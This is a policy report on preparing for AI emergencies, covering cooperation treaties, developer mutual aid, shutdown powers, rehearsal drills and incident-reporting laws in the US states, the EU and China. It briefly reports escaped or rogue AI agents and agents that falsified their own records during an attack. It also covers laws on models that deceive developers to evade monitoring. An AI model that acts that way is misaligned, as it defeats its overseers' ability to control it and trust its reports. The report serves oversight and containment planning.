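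Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) proposes more ambitious preparation. It expresses doubt that better summits will overcome the rivalry between the main AI powers, but says a crisis may create a narrow opening for cooperation. It therefore recommends that governments write agreements now so they can adopt them quickly if that happens.

Chatham House's main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to agree. Chatham House argues that for this approach to work with AI, states should settle the scope and main obligations of an agreement in advance, divide it into parts they can match to the crisis, and be ready to enforce it through existing bodies. They could leave the hardest arguments, such as who bears the costs, until the agreement takes effect.

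The precedent is more useful for writing rules after an emergency than for responding to one. Negotiators had years to deal with refrigerant gases, but they may have only hours to deal with an escaped AI system. Chatham House accepts that large forums would be too slow, and suggests that international organisations write their own emergency protocols, which would not need a new treaty each time. It also suggests that allied countries form rapid-response teams through the network of government AI institutes, whose members already do joint research and have agreements with developers.

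Mengesha describes arrangements that already work in other fields and that an AI agreement could copy. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain warning signs within a fixed time, even when they are uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to debate what a rating means. AI developers and governments could start with a shared set of emergency levels, although AI incidents have less clear boundaries than nuclear accidents.

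| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | What it lacks for an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber incident directive | Plan | Rules for a developer that is both source and victim |
| CISA playbook | Plan for sharing information | Command of a response |
| AI Action Plan | Intention | Equipment and staff in place |
| CAISI | Channel for testing | An emergency role and powers |
| Super Intelligence Force | Intention, with a named head | A known place in the chain of command |
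| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Channel, with a severity scale | A procedure for loss of control |
| UK register of AI risks | Intention | Named tasks and deadlines |
| US–China incident channel | Channel, announced but unproven | Known contacts and answering times |
| Chatham House's protocols | Intention, proposed by a think tank | Governments willing to draft them |

### Mutual aid between AI developers

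Developers already share some information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is an important channel, but it doesn't commit any member to lend people or equipment. A mutual aid agreement could add that commitment.

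| Help | What it would involve | Main obstacle | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic staff | Investigators who can read agents' records and search machines | They may learn a rival's trade secrets | Use a neutral team under contract |
| Clean computing capacity | Machines that the suspect system has never touched | A rival or its intruders could reach the weights | Lend a working AI service instead of machines |
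| Shared indicators | Addresses, account names and files linked to an attack | Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment | Send them through a body that removes the company's name |
| Jointly funded tools | Software to find copies of a model, or models vetted for analysing attacks | Companies may let others pay | Split the cost in advance |

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only after it had ended. To help during an emergency, a team like this would need signed confidentiality agreements, completed background checks and working accounts beforehand.

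Lending computing capacity is harder. Restoring a model on a rival's machines would mean copying the model's weights to another company during a security emergency. It would usually be safer for the rival to serve the affected customers with its own model. A hospital that used one developer's model to summarise patient records could change to another developer's, provided it had tested the replacement. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for British industrial companies, advises businesses to prepare to change models in this way.

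A shared team is cheaper if companies need it at different times. Suppose each of six developers has a 5 per cent chance of needing it in any month, independently of the others. Two or more would need it at once in about 3.3 per cent of months, so one team would usually be enough. But a flaw in software they all use, or in tests run by a contractor they share, could affect all six at once. SAFER, the nuclear industry's equipment pool, sized its stocks for an event that hits several reactors together, and AI developers would need to size a shared team for an incident that hits several of them together.

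Competition law is less of an obstacle to this help than companies may fear. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break it. The 2015 act, when in force, also exempts companies from competition law when they help each other investigate or limit a cyber threat, but not when they exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future products.

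A joint pause would be legally riskier, because if three rivals agreed by phone to stop training their best models, a customer could call it an agreement to restrict supply. Each developer could instead follow its own published rule on when to stop, or a government could order all three to stop.

Liability is the remaining difficulty. A borrowed engineer might delete the wrong files, or a warning might lead another company to shut down unnecessarily. The agreement could make the receiving company responsible for damage that helpers do in good faith, as American states do when they lend each other emergency crews. Helpers would still need insurance against claims from people who had not signed the agreement, such as customers of a service the helpers switched off.

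Even if companies overcome the legal obstacles, each still has a reason to leave the spending to others. Mengesha cites experiments in which people paid into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI developers are similarly unsure where the danger begins and what their rivals would do.

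His remedy is a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority running the registry would look for gaps, such as two companies counting on the same forensic firm. Participants that filed good plans might get access to public computing or government contracts, and a company that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

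The registry could expose conflicts with little effort, but companies have reasons to file vague plans. Mengesha notes that ambiguity helps them negotiate with regulators and rivals, and that clear triggers limit managers' discretion. He suggests keeping the detailed filings confidential, which would help but would also prevent outsiders from checking them. The authority would therefore need enough expertise to recognise an empty plan.

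### Who can order a company to stop

The US government has already forced a developer to switch off models in use. NEPIC reports that in 2026 the government ordered Anthropic under export control law to suspend access to Mythos and Fable for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The government feared that hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit security weaknesses. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone, and British customers had no warning.

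Export control law was a poor fit for the purpose. It governs who may receive a technology, so an order under it can affect harmless users abroad while an American company keeps running a dangerous model at home. British export law has a similar gap, because it would not directly stop a British company from using British technology.

One British MP has proposed filling the gap with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. This trigger is clearer than the one in export law, but "compromised" suggests an intruder, and a court might not apply the word to a system that escaped without outside help.

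The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the withdrawal of a high-risk AI system in some circumstances. NEPIC questions how this would work if the system ran outside the EU but caused harm inside it. A government in that position would need help from the country where the data centre is, which is another reason to arrange contacts between states beforehand.

A shutdown order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. The emergency contacts that a developer and its cloud provider have already agreed on should be able to take such an order from a government, and the two companies' contracts should protect the companies when they comply. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability to the customer.

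### The dispute over emergency powers

Officials who lack a suitable power in an emergency may lose hours looking for one, or use one that doesn't fit. Chatham House therefore wants governments to prepare powers that take effect automatically when stated conditions are met. These powers would include fast access to companies' data and temporary limits on operations, subject to court oversight and strict transparency.

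Britain once prepared for war this way, with War Books that set out what each part of government should do when a war began. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have designed or carried out the 1939 book without existing emergency powers and an unbroken series of earlier books going back to 1911. He also draws on the memoirs of a civil servant who worked on that book, which cast doubt on whether officials could simply activate a book they had never seen. Officials would likewise struggle to use powers that only a few lawyers know about.

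The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. Its main concern is US state governors. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" threat to life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, after governors had used their emergency powers, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had allowed indefinite extensions of emergency declarations, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless legislators extended them.

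Cato wants legislatures to set limits before an AI emergency:

- **An objective trigger.** Public anxiety or a developer's internal warning would not be enough. The governor might need findings from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- **Quick approval by legislators.** A declaration would lapse unless they ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Narrow scope and an expiry date.** The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.

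The two positions have much in common, since Chatham House also wants triggers defined in advance and limits set by courts. Cato says its reforms would not prevent a governor from acting in the first hours. The vote and the expiry date would not, but the objective trigger could cause delay. In the first hour, the developer may hold all the evidence, and an independent body might need days to examine it. If the law required that body's finding before any action, the governor could miss the only period when containment was possible.

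Legislators could resolve this by requiring more evidence for longer or broader orders. For example, a developer's documented warning could justify disconnecting one system from the internet for 72 hours. An extension would need an independent finding, and anything beyond 14 days would need a vote. An order affecting a whole data centre or public network would need independent confirmation from the start, unless waiting would clearly allow irreversible harm.

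Expiry dates are harder to apply if an escaped system may have left dormant copies, because investigators might find nothing for a month and still be unable to show that the danger had passed. Cato's requirement for new evidence at each renewal could then end a restriction too early, but a power with no expiry date could keep networks closed for years on suspicion alone. Legislators could allow one further renewal if a search of named machines is unfinished, and limit it to those machines.

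## Rehearsing a plan and judging whether it would work

A developer can have every contact, contract and legal power it needs and still discover during an emergency that a phone number is out of date or a shutdown script no longer runs. Exercises are the main way to find such faults beforehand. How useful an exercise is depends on what participants have to do, who grades them, and whether anyone fixes the faults that turn up.

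### Kinds of exercise

Exercises differ in whether people describe what they would do or actually do it. The types in the table come from *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020).

| Type | What happens | What it can test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Participants talk through a scenario, often with days compressed into hours | Whether people know their roles, and whether two organisations' plans conflict | Speed, equipment, and whether anyone answers the phone |
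| Drill | One team carries out one task, such as cancelling a set of passwords | Whether the tool works and how long the task takes | How the task fits with everybody else's work |
| Functional, or command post | Managers run their emergency centres in real time while outside events stay simulated | Decisions, and messages between organisations | Whether front-line staff could carry out the orders |
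| Full-scale | Several organisations mobilise staff and equipment | Most of the response, including transport and connections | Events that differ from the scenario |

Organisers can run a drill or a larger live exercise with or without warning. If they announce it, staff may arrive rested, with the manual open and the most experienced people on shift. An unannounced exercise tests whoever is on duty, much as an emergency would, but it also disrupts sleep and work more.

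Tabletop exercises are cheap and useful for introducing a new plan, so organisations usually hold them first. Live exercises have exposed many problems that discussion had not revealed. England's health service requires hospitals to test communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year, and hold both a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years. An AI developer could follow the same pattern, but it would need live exercises more often because its systems and staff change faster than a hospital's.

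### How to run an exercise

1. The organiser chooses one question to answer, such as whether the night shift can stop every run of a given model within half an hour. A general aim like "test our readiness" gives the graders nothing to grade.
2. The organiser writes a scenario that breaks an assumption of the plan. If the plan relies on the company's chat service, the scenario takes the service away.
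3. Before the exercise, the organiser writes down the times and results that will count as a pass. Machine records are the best measure. They can show when a login stopped working, which may be well after someone reported cancelling it.
4. Graders who neither wrote the plan nor manage the participants record what happens.
5. Each fault gets an owner and a deadline, and the organisation repeats the test after the repair.

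Organisers often neglect the second step, because a scenario in which the plan fails may embarrass the people who wrote it. Japan held a national nuclear drill every year before the Fukushima accident. Officials were supposed to direct the response from an emergency centre about three miles from the plant. In March 2011 the earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications. The building had no filters against radioactive particles, and staff abandoned it within days. A drill that began with the loss of the centre would have forced officials to choose another site.

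The fifth step also often fails. Skryabina and colleagues cite research in which health exercises and real incidents kept producing the same lessons, which suggests that organisations had recorded the lessons without acting on them.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

Severe emergencies are rare, so researchers have few chances to compare organisations that practised with those that did not. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002. The study found many anecdotes about better responses but little systematic data for comparing programmes.

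The Manchester Arena bombing was one of the few natural tests of a rehearsed plan. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health services in the region had held two exercises on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. One was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. In the other, staff worked in real time through a simulated bombing and shooting with 187 casualties.

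Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared the 36 who had taken part in an exercise beforehand with the 50 who had not, using 18 measures of training, performance, equipment and staffing. The groups differed clearly on only one measure. Those who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher, at 3.61 on average against 3.06, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with 18 comparisons (*p* = 0.001). But the two groups rated their own performance almost equally.

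All 18 measures were participants' opinions, and the survey did not measure response times or patients' outcomes. Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, which overstates what an opinion survey can show. But the comparison may understate the benefit. Some staff who had missed the exercises said they relied on colleagues who had attended, so practice could have helped both groups.

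The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular changes. Staff had found and fixed a problem with blood supplies before the attack. One clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise. Ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take, because the hospitals had already tested their numbers. Twenty-four of 28 people who had attended the live exercise said it had made a difference, compared with 5 of 13 for the tabletop exercise. These numbers are small and some people attended both, but the results suggest that practising tasks is more useful than discussing them.

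Wider reviews add little about real emergencies. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies with lessons for designing exercises. Ten evaluated a single exercise, mostly through participants' feedback and organisers' reflections. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The review describes research on how exercises affect real performance as underdeveloped.

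In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa*, participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. Countries that had practised together reported a better response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but this is also their own assessment.

A 2022 survey of 550 breached organisations by IBM, which sells incident response services, put the average cost of a data breach at $3.26 million for those with a response team and a tested plan, and $5.92 million for those with neither. Companies that test their plans probably also have better security in general, so the survey cannot show how much of the $2.66 million difference came from testing.

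Independent graders, rather than the participants, assess nuclear exercises. The NRC counts how often a plant's staff classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures correctly and on time. It increases its scrutiny if the success rate over two years drops below 90 per cent, but almost every plant stays above that threshold. The grading identifies specific faults, such as a late notification, and gives operators a reason to fix them, but it shows much less about whether the plan as a whole would work.

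In 2003 James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, led a state-commissioned review of the emergency plans for Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City. His team concluded that the exercises were of limited use in identifying weaknesses and that the plans took too little account of people who would leave without being ordered to, as many had at Three Mile Island. FEMA still found later that year that the plans gave reasonable assurance that the public could be protected. An exercise that tests only whether county staff can reach one another by phone cannot show how traffic would move in an evacuation.

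### AI exercises on record

The US government's first AI security exercise with private companies took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. That allowed an average of less than five minutes of speaking time per expert. They discussed a cyber incident in an AI-enabled system and how to share information about it.

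The main benefit was modest. A CISA official said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact. A second tabletop, hosted by Scale AI, tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook. Its participants included infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In total, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. Neither exercise required anyone to shut down a system under time pressure.

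RAND has run a game that comes closer to simulating a loss of control over AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour game, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks. The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, and a response suited to an attack by China was incompatible with one suited to a rogue agent. They wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

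These games are good at revealing what a plan ought to contain. They cannot test a plan, because the players had none to follow. The same is true of most government work since:

- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten RAND exercises with 119 participants on biological threats made with AI.
- The Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 to explore possible futures, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.
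- The US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for half a day in April 2026. The scenario was an AI-driven attack on Army networks, but EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* gives the purpose as faster adoption of AI tools for defence.

Britain is still deciding how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government announced on 12 October 2026 that it would set up a specialist capability for major incidents, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The Cabinet Office warns in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the ones governments normally prepare for. That makes timed exercises especially important once there is a procedure.

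Live cyber exercises already provide a model. In NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, about 1,800 people spent seven days defending virtual versions of their own countries' networks against a team of NATO hackers. A map showed whose electricity grid was working, which gave a result that an outsider could check. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reported that one of Ireland's two teams lost control of its grid for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes, while the other never did. The reporter found AI "oddly peripheral" to the exercise.

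AI companies mostly keep their rehearsals private. Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through scenarios for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought a large cyberattack was the most likely, and many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. That forecast is disputed. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* reports that when Anthropic's chief executive warned of agents taking over the internet, the technology chief of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched".

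*AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios article republished in Ya Libnan, mostly describes planning for the political reaction. The companies expected a public revolt and attempts in Congress to shut down AI, and focused mainly on educating members of Congress beforehand. The only technical preparation the article mentions is "red-teaming for worst-case scenarios", with nothing about who would disconnect what. The companies may run technical drills that the reporters did not hear about. OpenAI said that its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, which sounds like tabletop exercises. Anthropic declined to comment.

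### Clarke's "fantasy documents"

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some emergency plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations can write realistic plans for events they have handled before, because they have learned from their mistakes. When an event has no precedent, they still face pressure to show that they can control it. The plans they write then serve mainly to reassure regulators, the public and often the planners themselves, who may sincerely believe in them.

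Clarke found that such plans gain credibility by treating the unfamiliar event as a version of a familiar one. His cases included American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war, plans for cleaning up very large oil spills, and the Shoreham reactor's evacuation plan. At Shoreham, the power company drew on experience of evacuations from ordinary disasters, but its opponents disputed that people would behave the same way in a reactor meltdown.

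BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico fits his description closely. The federal regulator had approved the plan, which was in force when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. It covered a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the actual flow at its peak, and listed equipment that was supposed to recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. Over the 87 days of the spill, skimming vessels collected roughly 150,000 barrels in total, about 3 per cent of the 4.9 million released.

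The plan also listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none live there, and its contacts included a scientist who had died years earlier. Members of Congress found that three other oil companies' plans also listed walruses. ExxonMobil's plan had 40 pages on dealing with the media and nine on removing oil. Above all, BP had no proven device ready to seal a well a mile under water. The industry has since built such devices and stored them on the Gulf coast, where inspectors can see them.

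The Manchester hospitals, by contrast, had what Clarke's terms would class as relevant experience to plan from. Mass casualties were rare there, but surgeons, ambulance crews and blood bank staff knew from daily work what each patient would need. The exercises then tested whether those services could handle the number of patients in the plan.

The same attack also showed that an exercise had failed to improve the police's plan. When police rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack in May 2016, the duty officer in the control room became overloaded and was slow to inform the other emergency services. A public inquiry found in 2022 that the police had not fixed this problem before the bombing. That night, the duty officer was again overloaded and failed to pass on a crucial declaration, and firefighters reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion.

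Clarke's argument applies to some parts of an AI response plan more than others. Cancelling passwords, stopping training runs and calling a cloud provider are ordinary tasks, and a developer can time them on its own systems. Planners can also draw on the incidents of 2026. They have no comparable tests or incidents to draw on when planning how to recover control of a system that has spread through several countries' infrastructure, so confidence in such a plan deserves suspicion. A developer can reduce the risk of unjustified confidence by stating which parts of its plan it has tested and under what conditions.

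### An unannounced drill at night

The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A developer can run a drill to look for that kind of failure. In an example with invented figures, a developer's agents use 1,200 credentials across its own systems and two cloud providers, and its plan calls for cancelling all of them within 35 minutes of an alert, at any hour.

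An internal audit team places a harmless test credential beside each real one. The cancellation command works on both kinds, but the team limits it to the test credentials during the drill so that customers lose nothing. A program tries every test credential once a minute and records when each one stops working. The auditors ask each research team and cloud provider for a list of its real credentials, because the company's central register may not include all 1,200.

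The auditors start the drill at 02:40 on a Sunday by triggering an alert about an agent using unapproved logins. Only they, the head of security and a contact at each cloud provider know it is a drill.

| Step | Target, minutes after the alert | Measured | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer answers the page | 5 | 4 | The roster is out of date or has no working back-up |
| Staff identify the agent's job and accounts | 15 | 22 | The register is incomplete or hard to search |
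| Someone authorises cancelling everything | 20 | 41 | The duty officer lacks authority, or is afraid to use it |
| Staff start the cancellation script | 25 | 49 | The script needs a person or password that isn't available |
| 99 per cent of credentials stop working | 35 | 63 | Some systems accept credentials after their cancellation |
| All credentials stop working | 35 | Not by 120, when the drill ended | Some credentials are outside the script's reach |

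Staff reached the 99 per cent target 28 minutes late, and they spent 14 of those minutes waiting for authorisation. The written plan allowed the duty officer to act alone, but the officer rang a director first. The company can fix this at almost no cost by telling duty officers that it will support them after a false alarm, which would save much more time than a faster script.

The last row shows the most serious failure. Three credentials still worked after two hours, all in an account that a research team had opened without telling security. A success rate of 99.75 per cent is not enough here, because an agent may use one surviving credential to create others, as happened at OpenAI.

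After the repairs, the auditors repeat the drill on another night with a different duty officer. One pass is weak evidence, because a plan that would fail on one night in five would still pass a single drill 80 per cent of the time. The chance of such a plan passing every drill falls below 5 per cent only after 14 drills (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). Short, frequent drills are therefore more useful than one elaborate annual exercise.

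Because the drill uses test credentials, it does not show what would break if staff cancelled the real ones, so the developer should occasionally cancel real ones in a research cluster. The drill's imaginary agent also does nothing to keep its access, so in a later drill a team of hackers could play the agent and try to keep one login working.

One risk of unannounced drills is that someone may act on a false emergency. In November 1979, a recorded exercise scenario appeared to American air-defence staff as a real missile attack. Checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends exercise credentials that expire and durable labels on exercise data. An AI developer's auditors should also stay on the line throughout the drill so that they can stop it if staff are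 about to call the police or a real alert arrives.

### Signs of a paper plan

An inspector can look for most of these signs before running any exercise:

- Phone numbers don't work, or the plan names people who have left.
- The text would fit another company equally well, or describes equipment the developer doesn't own.
- The plan claims a speed or capacity that nobody has measured.
- It has more detail on press statements and briefing politicians than on stopping the system.
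- Each important step needs approval from someone who is asleep at night.
- It assumes that the chat service, login system and logs will all work during the incident.
- It relies on an outside firm that has promised the same staff to other clients.
- Staff always know the date of an exercise and have never failed one.
- The last exercise led to a list of faults, but nobody can say who fixed them or when the team tested the repairs.

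## What laws and official guidance require of AI developers

Detecting a response plan that exists only on paper requires someone whose job is to check. For a nuclear plant, that is a regulator that can withhold a licence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish how they respond to severe incidents, but the developers decide what the response is, and nobody has to approve it.

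### The duty to describe a response

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). All three laws apply to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

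Each of these large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. One is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and that phrase is the whole duty to plan a response. Another is preventing the theft of unreleased model weights. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

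None of the three laws requires a developer to rehearse its response or keep tools ready. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

Because a company must follow whatever it publishes, a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. For example, one developer might promise to test its shutdown command every three months, while another writes only that it has appropriate response processes. If neither runs a test for a year, California could fine the first but would struggle to fine the second. A developer can also withdraw a promise, because SB 53 lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

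Outsiders might not see the most useful parts of a framework, because companies can black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They could probably black out a shutdown procedure on these grounds. In California, companies must keep the full version for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

New York's disclosure requirement resembles a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers owners, addresses and three contact people, but not emergencies. The main contact's job is to receive official inquiries, not to answer calls at night. The state office that administers the act can add reporting and publication requirements, so it could later ask for more about response plans.

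Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in US law. The auditor can see unredacted material and must assess the company's internal controls. If the company had promised quarterly drills, the auditor could ask for records of them. But the auditor must judge whether the company complied with the law, which is easier than judging whether its plan would work.

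### When theft or loss of control counts as an incident

New York and Illinois share California's definition of a critical safety incident, which leaves out weight theft and loss of control unless somebody is hurt or killed. All three laws also include two other kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
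- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Under the three laws, deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. For example, a developer would generally not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. It injured nobody, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. The deception category excludes deception in a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so this exception may not apply. Whether the incident fits the category would then depend on whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The public might never learn how OpenAI or the state decided this, because incident reports are exempt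 from California's public records law.

SB 53 protects employees more generously. It covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which for this purpose include theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss. Suppose a chief executive overrules a duty officer who wants to shut a system down. If the officer has good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, the officer can tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

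### How fast developers must report

| Law or guidance | Usual deadline | Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | Who receives the usual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovering the incident | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
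| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The deadline depends on the type of harm | The EU's AI Office |
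| China's emergency guidelines | Zhang and colleagues mention none | Zhang and colleagues mention none | Zhang and colleagues do not name a recipient |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency | An under secretary of commerce |

The states' 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone. A developer that foresees the first death may therefore have no duty to warn anyone, unless the model has also deceived the developer.

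All of these deadlines are too long to help stop an incident in progress. California's deadline is 15 days, whereas a nuclear reactor operator must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Developers file their reports through a secure web portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The agency must review each report, but SB 53 does not assign it a role in responding to incidents.

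The state laws and the federal bill also do not explicitly require developers to tell the victim. After OpenAI recorded its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, the company took 29 days to email the agency responsible for the portal. A prompt report to an American official would have helped Australia only if the official had passed it on.

### Penalties in the states

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) reports that the amendment lowering them became law on 27 March 2026. In Illinois, the maximum is $3 million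 per violation, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, which was written before the governor signed the bill.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, and 0.005 per cent for one that makes $20 billion. California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones.

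### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must still show by other means that it complies with the act.

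Developers that sign agree to write a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. The framework defines risk tiers by what a model can do, and it must include at least one tier that no current model has reached. Developers also estimate when their models might pass the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare. The tiers, like OpenAI's, do not rank incidents under way.

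The code treats loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks, and describes it as people being unable to reliably direct or shut down an AI system. The five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies if an intruder or the model itself copies the model's weights, even if nobody has been injured. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could therefore face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

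### China's emergency guidelines

China has added AI to its existing disaster response system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". The country's Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, has four phases: preparing for and preventing emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding.

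A national standards committee called TC260 applied these phases to AI in its *Emergency Response Guidelines for Security of Generative AI Services*, issued in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines:

- sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity;
- cover AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, among other incidents;
- recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of what goes into a model and what comes out;
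- call on providers to invest in preparation beforehand and to assess their own response afterwards.

This document, with its four levels, is the only one in the comparison that ranks AI incidents by severity, as nuclear rules rank emergencies. But it is only guidance, and Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. A separate, non-binding framework added the prevention of loss of control as a principle in 2025. Zhang and colleagues mention no specific procedure for stolen model weights.

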